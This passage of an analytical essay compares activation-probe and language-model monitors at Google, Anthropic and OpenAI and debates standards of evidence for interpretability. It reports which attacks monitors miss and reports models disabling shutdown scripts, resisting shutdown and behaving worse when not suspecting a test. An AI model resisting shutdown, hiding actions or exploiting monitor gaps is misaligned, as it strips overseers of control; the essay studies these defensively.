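| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers built the long prompts themselves, by surrounding short requests with public code, and designed the new probe after seeing the old ones fail. The result shows that they fixed this failure, but not how well the new probe would work on kinds of input that nobody has thought to test.

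Whether the probe or Flash is better depends on how much a missed attack matters. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04%, lower than any probe, and the selected probe scored 2.64%. In an earlier version, which counted false alarms fifty times as much as missed attacks and used thresholds chosen for that weighting, the selected probe scored 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. The original attention probe also did well on that version, at 0.94%, even though it missed 92% of long attacks, which anyone choosing a monitor by the combined figure alone could easily have overlooked.

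### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A company can use both a probe and a language model. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes some cases to one that needs more. In Google's version, the system accepts the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends cases with scores in between to the language model.

The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower combined error than Flash alone, and used Flash on under 10% of cases. Flash was more accurate than the probe overall, but the two make different mistakes, so accepting the probe's confident classifications can correct some of Flash's errors. Among attacks using known jailbreaks, for example, Flash missed more than three times as many as the probe.

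The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers made the comparison by trying different thresholds on the test data. The test also contained far more attacks and borderline questions than ordinary traffic would, so a deployed system could pass a quite different share of cases to Flash.

Cascades also don't solve the hardest problem, adaptive attacks, in which attackers change their approach until something works. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks, and they report no error rates from live traffic.

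### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic has published results from live traffic for a monitor that looks for conversations in which Claude is helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score is high enough, a small language model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

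From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

The researchers compared this system with three that had no probe. They also paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks, and counted one as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

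| System | Cost (older system = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One language model reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

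The probe's clearest benefit is that it uses little compute. In the cascade of two language models, the model that screened all the traffic accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost none would reduce the total from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also escalated 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which brings the total down to 3.5.

The number of jailbreaks found is weaker evidence. If the probe-based cascade were only as robust as the cascade of two language models, we would expect testers to find about 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance that they would find one or none. Testers can also miss weaknesses. For the cascade of two language models, the paid testers found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated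 tools.

Recorded attacks provide better evidence that the probe improves detection. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, averaging the probe's score with a small language model's let fewer attacks through than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two language models, apparently because the two language models made more of the same errors. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference. Most studies of probes don't compare adding a probe with adding another text classifier.

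The probe did not reduce refusals, however. Both of the more recent systems without a probe refused less traffic. Most of the fall from 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise came from something other than the probe. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system on 5,000 sampled conversations, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that system refused only 0.073% of traffic.

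A refusal rate is also different from a false-alarm rate. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, so it wrongly refused at most that much, but somebody would have to read a sample of the refusals to find out how many were mistakes. The mistakes may fall mainly on a few kinds of user. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more alarms than the language models did, so chemists and biologists could be wrongly refused far more often than the average user.

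### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses activation probes to detect misbehaviour by AI agents working inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system in which the probes are the first stage. The later stages are, in order, a language model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human responders.

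An earlier OpenAI monitor read only text. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reports that a language model examined the agents' actions and written reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI considered the system useful in practice but could not yet confidently measure what it missed in real traffic. OpenAI later used probes, which suggests that it saw some advantage in reading activations as well, though the advantage may have been speed or cost rather than accuracy.

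Language models probably account for nearly all of the 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in August, so the figure doesn't show how highly OpenAI values probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small language model.

### What the companies have made public

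| Evidence | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Selected probe: 0.7% of ordinary short test prompts | At most 0.05% of live traffic | Further layers of review follow the probes |
| Missed cases | Selected probe: 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on the kind | One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts by testers | In March, could not confidently measure misses by its text monitor |
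| Recorded attacks or incidents | Known jailbreaks applied to test prompts | About 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing | Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks |
| Live traffic | Samples of user prompts in the test data | Month-long shadow deployment | Audits of current internal traffic |

Google's figures are the most detailed on misses, and Anthropic's are the most informative about cost and refusals in real use. OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents check whether the monitor would have caught something that really happened, which tests on invented attacks can't do. The results may still overstate how well the monitor works if its designers studied the same incidents while building it.

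Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues estimate what share of harmful conversations their systems miss in live traffic. Without that estimate, a low alarm rate could mean either that there is little misuse or that the monitor misses most of it.

### What surveillance would require

To estimate misses, a company has to examine traffic that its monitor passed as harmless. A simple random sample would be inefficient, because harmful conversations are so rare. The company can instead divide the traffic by score, sample more heavily where misses are likelier, and scale up the results:

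estimated misses = Σ *N*ₛ × (*m*ₛ / *n*ₛ)

Here *N*ₛ is the number of conversations in score band *s*, *n*ₛ is the number examined, and *m*ₛ is the number of those that are harmful.

Suppose a monitor catches 300 harmful conversations and passes 9.5 million others. Half a million of these scored just below the threshold. Reviewers examine 10,000 of them and find 4 harmful ones, which implies about 200 misses in that band. They also examine 20,000 of the nine million with lower scores and find none. The best estimate is then that the monitor catches 300 of 500 harmful conversations, or 60%. But finding none in 20,000 is compatible with up to 1,350 misses among the nine million, in which case the monitor would catch only about 16%. To rule this out, reviewers would have to examine many more of the lower-scoring conversations.

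The reviewers also need a way to recognise harm without relying on the probe, and users' reactions can provide one. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether the model was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the user asked for code to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the code deleted entire rows. This approach needs no access to activations and can reveal problems that no probe was trained to detect. However, it would be a poor way to find what a misuse monitor misses, because someone who has just received help with a cyberattack has no reason to be upset.

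Developers need to revalidate a monitor for each new model, and Google's experience suggests they should also do so for new kinds of input. If a product starts accepting much longer prompts, its probe may become almost useless on them while remaining just as accurate on short ones. Users or models may also adapt to a monitor, so its accuracy can fall after release. Developers therefore need fresh test cases as well as the original ones.

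A log of harms from false alarms would include refused requests, suspended accounts, interrupted work and reviewers' time. At Anthropic's refusal rate, ten million exchanges would produce 5,000 refusals. If people judged a random 500 of these, the company could estimate fairly precisely how many were mistakes and check whether the mistakes were concentrated among scientists. Appeals alone would be a biased sample, because many people who are refused will leave without appealing.

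The company should also decide in advance when it would withdraw the monitor, because engineers and managers can excuse almost any result once they have built and announced it. The company might withdraw it if it catches less than a stated share of new test attacks, or if a replacement would catch as many with fewer false alarms. The rule should also name the replacement, because switching off a mediocre monitor could leave users with no protection. Anthropic, for example, could fall back on its cascade of two language models, at about eight times the cost.

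A company that checks its own monitor has an incentive to set easy tests. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they would detect a rogue agent and that they cover every place where the company uses agents internally. An accuracy study could easily overlook coverage, because even a perfect probe misses everything on a system where nobody has installed it. monika_j and Hobbhahn carry out such evaluations, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the gap they describe is real.

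### Whether a working probe counts as interpretability

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. Deployed probes use the same technique for monitoring, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In its experiments, Anthropic trained a probe to imitate the scores a language model gave after reading the text. The probe worked best when it read all the layers at once, so it doesn't indicate where in the model the relevant processing happens.

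Kramár and colleagues at Google designed probes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and its final choice did about as well as the researchers' best design, with no statistically significant difference. Some of the later programs worked even though their comments described ideas, such as "Holographic Attention", that the researchers found hard to understand.

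Interpretability arguably still deserves some credit. Researchers in the field showed that simple classifiers could read useful information from activations, and companies now save a lot of computing as a result. In Anthropic's tests, the probe also made different errors from text classifiers, so access to the model's internals seems to have had a benefit besides speed.

A company's success with probes is evidence that interpretability can detect a known property, which is one of the jobs people want it to do. It isn't evidence that interpretability can explain an incident or find a fault that nobody has named, and it gives no reason to expect more from sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis. To test whether understanding a model helps to monitor it, two teams with the same budget could each build a probe, one guided by an explanation of how the model represents attack requests and the other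 by automated search. Researchers could then compare the probes on kinds of input that neither team had seen.

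## Proposed standards of evidence, and the case against judging by usefulness

A company can run a good monitor without understanding the model behind it. Some interpretability researchers would welcome more results like this, while others think this would abandon the field's purpose. They disagree about how much evidence of usefulness a method needs before people rely on it or fund more work. Since December 2025, four groups have proposed standards for that evidence.

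### What the four proposals demand

Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely a study specifies an action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability research. A study is concrete but unvalidated if it specifies exactly what engineers should change but nobody has tried the change.

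Orgad and colleagues propose a checklist with six steps: choose a specific problem, decide who will act on the results, propose an action, carry it out and measure the effect, use large models and realistic data, and judge the work by practical measures. The last step includes beating ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve".

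This is the most complete of the four proposals, but its standard for high validation is looser than that of a medical utility trial. Orgad and colleagues' examples of work that is both concrete and validated include the AlphaZero chess study, which had no comparison group, and Anthropic's use of activations in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a case report.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a goal for future AI systems and looks for a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If the goal is to discover hidden aims in powerful systems, the proxy task might be to discover an aim that colleagues have planted in a current model. Researchers try the easiest methods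 first, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. White-box methods would have required a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the investigation. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

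A proxy task is a surrogate measure and can mislead in the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal. They set no threshold for how well performance on the proxy must predict success at the goal, and nobody could check such a threshold for models that don't exist yet.

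Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model that uses the masculine form for "the doctor" in Spanish, with one neuron controlling the choice of gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model is biased. To decide between them, researchers have to predict how the neuron will respond to a female doctor and then test that prediction.

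Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on, meet none. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probes get a clear pass only on reproducibility. Even that seems generous, because Lee and colleagues want an interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and the deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested worked well on some datasets and failed on others.

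Lee and colleagues don't ask whether a simpler method would give the same answer. A developer who already suspects gender bias could test the translation model on sentences about female doctors without looking at any neurons.

Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and a protocol that combines them. The framework is part of their discussion of circuits and causal verification, so it mainly concerns whether a proposed mechanism is real. They treat usefulness separately, and one of the open problems they list is when anyone needs to understand a mechanism at all. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

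| Proposal | Analytical validity | Clinical validity | Utility | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Results should hold across random seeds | Results should hold across models and settings | Central, with ordinary methods as baselines | Not required |
| Nanda and colleagues | Left largely to researchers' judgement | Tested on the proxy task | Estimated from the proxy task | Not required |
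| Lee and colleagues | Central | Tested by predictions about new inputs | Not required | Not required |
| Barez and colleagues | Central | Generalisation is an open problem | Discussed separately, under safety applications | Failure in deployment is a listed risk |

The first three proposals and Zhou and colleagues' trial-like programme for genomics would all let a developer stop measuring once a method is in use. Orgad and colleagues come closest to requiring a context of use, since their first two steps are to name a problem and an audience. Similarly, the "potential diagnostics" argument holds that developers should name a fault.

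### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, Anthropic's team made a similar one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now puts more effort into research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

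One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

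Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. That may be true, but in the incidents Anthropic has described, investigators learned more from replaying the model's decisions with changed facts than from its activations. Anthropic's need for better white-box methods is a good reason to work on them, but it is not much evidence of how well the current ones work.

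### The case against judging by usefulness

Critics of these standards argue that basic science becomes useful late and in ways nobody can plan. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar argument by David Bau, that we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful insights.

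In 2021, interpretability researchers described induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. According to Orgad and colleagues, this work directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later alternative to the standard architecture for language models. Yet a reviewer who applied their checklist in 2021 would probably have given the work a low score.

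Nanda and colleagues accept that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected exploration, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because they enjoy it. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then finding a task that tests any resulting insight. Newton and Darwin are also hand-picked cases, and nobody knows how many equally curious people spent their careers on ideas that led nowhere.

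Two weeks seems short, and Lindsey's team is a partial counterexample. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The team's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

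*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of full understanding more directly. Gao argues that a programmer who looks for a fault by printing a few values at a time learns slowly and can easily be misled, while one using a debugger that shows the program's whole state may discover many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that if people understand why a safety technique works on present models, it is more likely to keep working on future ones, or they will at least have some warning before it fails.

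Gao, of OpenAI, doesn't accept that ambitious research lacks feedback. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, so researchers have plenty of room to measure improvement. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the new work, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the older study explained an existing model.

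A commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because to be sure of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that could make the answer wrong. Nanda and colleagues make a more practical objection. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and now believe they would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. Gao's measures are stricter than reconstruction error, but they too could improve for years without anyone getting better at finding faults.

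Another worry is that today's tasks reward shallow methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability methods require extra resources but compete with black-box methods that don't. Work survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it has produced any understanding. Google's experience with automated search supports this, since some of the resulting probes worked well for reasons their developers found hard to follow.

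Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. In one project, researchers found SAE features that seemed to represent whether a model recognised a person or thing. If so, changing the features should change when the model says "I don't know". As predicted, one change made the model invent facts instead, and the opposite change made it say "I don't know" to easy questions. Researchers could have changed the model's answers in other ways, so the result matters mainly as a successful prediction.

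This answers the objection only for people who choose such tasks. If funders and conferences reward whatever scores best on misuse detection, they will get better misuse detectors. Those would help companies and their users, but the field would be no better at finding faults that nobody has described yet.

The hardest objection to answer is that future models may stop revealing their reasoning in words. The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini wrote down what it was trying to do, and the best tools on AuditBench worked by getting models to reveal in text what they were hiding. If future models reason silently or hide their reasoning on purpose, these comparisons will have overstated how well black-box methods will work.

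Researchers can build a proxy task for that future too. Nanda and colleagues suggest imitating work on a superhuman model, whose answers people can't judge, by showing a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not to the researchers. For silent reasoning, researchers could choose problems that a model solves without writing any steps and whose intermediate step they already know, then compare how well different methods recover that step. Hiding a model's written reasoning from investigators would be a poor substitute, because the model's activations probably contain the words it is about to write, and a method could score well by reading those. The test of silent reasoning would also need a baseline that is given only the question and answer, because a language model can often guess the missing step from those.

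Future models might reason in lists of numbers rather than words, but Nanda and colleagues think nobody knows enough about what such models will look like to study them productively now. The possibility of such models is a good reason to keep funding white-box research, but an auditor choosing a tool for a current model should still go by how the tools compare today.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise: training AI assistants to do the interpreting. An assistant first learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, a task with checkable answers, and then learns to answer people's questions. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the part that answers sees only this list, which keeps the answers tied to the activations. Developers could improve such a system just by adding data and computing power.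 They would still have to test its explanations separately, because good predictions don't guarantee true explanations. Natural language autoencoders, for example, have reconstructed activations accurately while producing partly false descriptions.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

People who want to use a method can leave this dispute unsettled and ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm, as the Biomarkers Consortium does with medical tests. The same natural language autoencoder or probe might be ready for one use years before it is ready for another.

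| Use | Stages to pass | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses to an investigator | Basic controls, then a comparison with simpler tools | A few hours of the investigator's time | The fault stays hidden unless another tool finds it |
| Choosing conversations for human review | All four, with accuracy measured on real traffic | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | Harm from a conversation that nobody reads |
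| Supporting the release of a model | All four, across many models, with independent confirmation | A delayed release | A dangerous model in wide use |

#### A tool for generating hypotheses

A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful to an investigator who checks every suggestion by other means. If checking a suggestion takes two hours and a correct one saves 30 hours of searching, the tool saves time overall when more than one suggestion in 15 is correct (2/30). If only one in 50 is correct, the investigator spends 100 hours on checks for every 30 hours saved.

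The investigator doesn't need to know the method's sensitivity, but does need a control, such as a language model that reads only the transcript. If that model makes equally good suggestions, the activations add nothing. The comparison with simpler tools can be small, as long as it counts the hours people spend on false leads. If the investigator starts to treat a lack of suggestions as a sign that the model being investigated is fine, a new comparison is needed, because that is a different use and it depends on how much the tool misses.

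#### A filter backed by human review

Reviewers can correct a filter's false alarms, so the main drawback is the time this takes. With a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading a day. At a rate of one in a hundred, it would be 500 hours, and the company would probably raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of the conversations the filter is meant to catch.

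Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't catch the ones the filter misses, so the company needs to estimate the filter's sensitivity before relying on it and regularly sample unflagged conversations afterwards. It should also compare the filter with the best text classifier that costs no more to run.

The reviewers are part of the system, so the company has to test them too. It could give some harmless conversations high scores, mix them into the queue, and count how often reviewers confirm them as harmful. If reviewers simply agree with the score, the decisions are effectively automatic, and the company should demand the much lower false-alarm rate that automatic decisions require.

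#### A reading offered as grounds for releasing a model

Here the developer wants to show that something is absent, such as a hidden harmful aim. Suppose that experts put the chance of such an aim at 10%. A method that detects 80% of these aims, with false alarms on 5% of innocent models, finds nothing. The chance that the model has a harmful aim falls to about 2.3%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

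That would be useful evidence. But if the 80% detection rate was measured on planted aims and the method detects only 30% of natural ones, the chance falls only to 7.6%, and the developer has learned very little from the clean reading.

To be reasonably confident that the method's sensitivity is above 95%, researchers would have to test it on about 60 models with separately made hidden aims and miss none. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours. Even a perfect score on 60 planted aims would not show how well the method detects natural ones, and nobody has a collection of those to test it on. No current method has passed the clinical validity stage for this use.

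Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. They also describe verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is more pessimistic. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

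An interpretability reading that finds no problem can still be one of several arguments for releasing a model. If it is used this way, an outside evaluator should be able to repeat the analysis, as Baggerly and Coombes did with Duke's cancer predictions. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was not such a check. However, Jurkovic and colleagues began the review before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

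Much weaker evidence is enough to justify delaying a release. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic steered it away from suspecting a test. Anthropic didn't have to rule out side effects of the steering to decide that the 0% was no longer reassuring. If the 8% had been misleading, the company would have lost some time on further tests, whereas wrongly trusting the 0% could have affected everyone who used the model.
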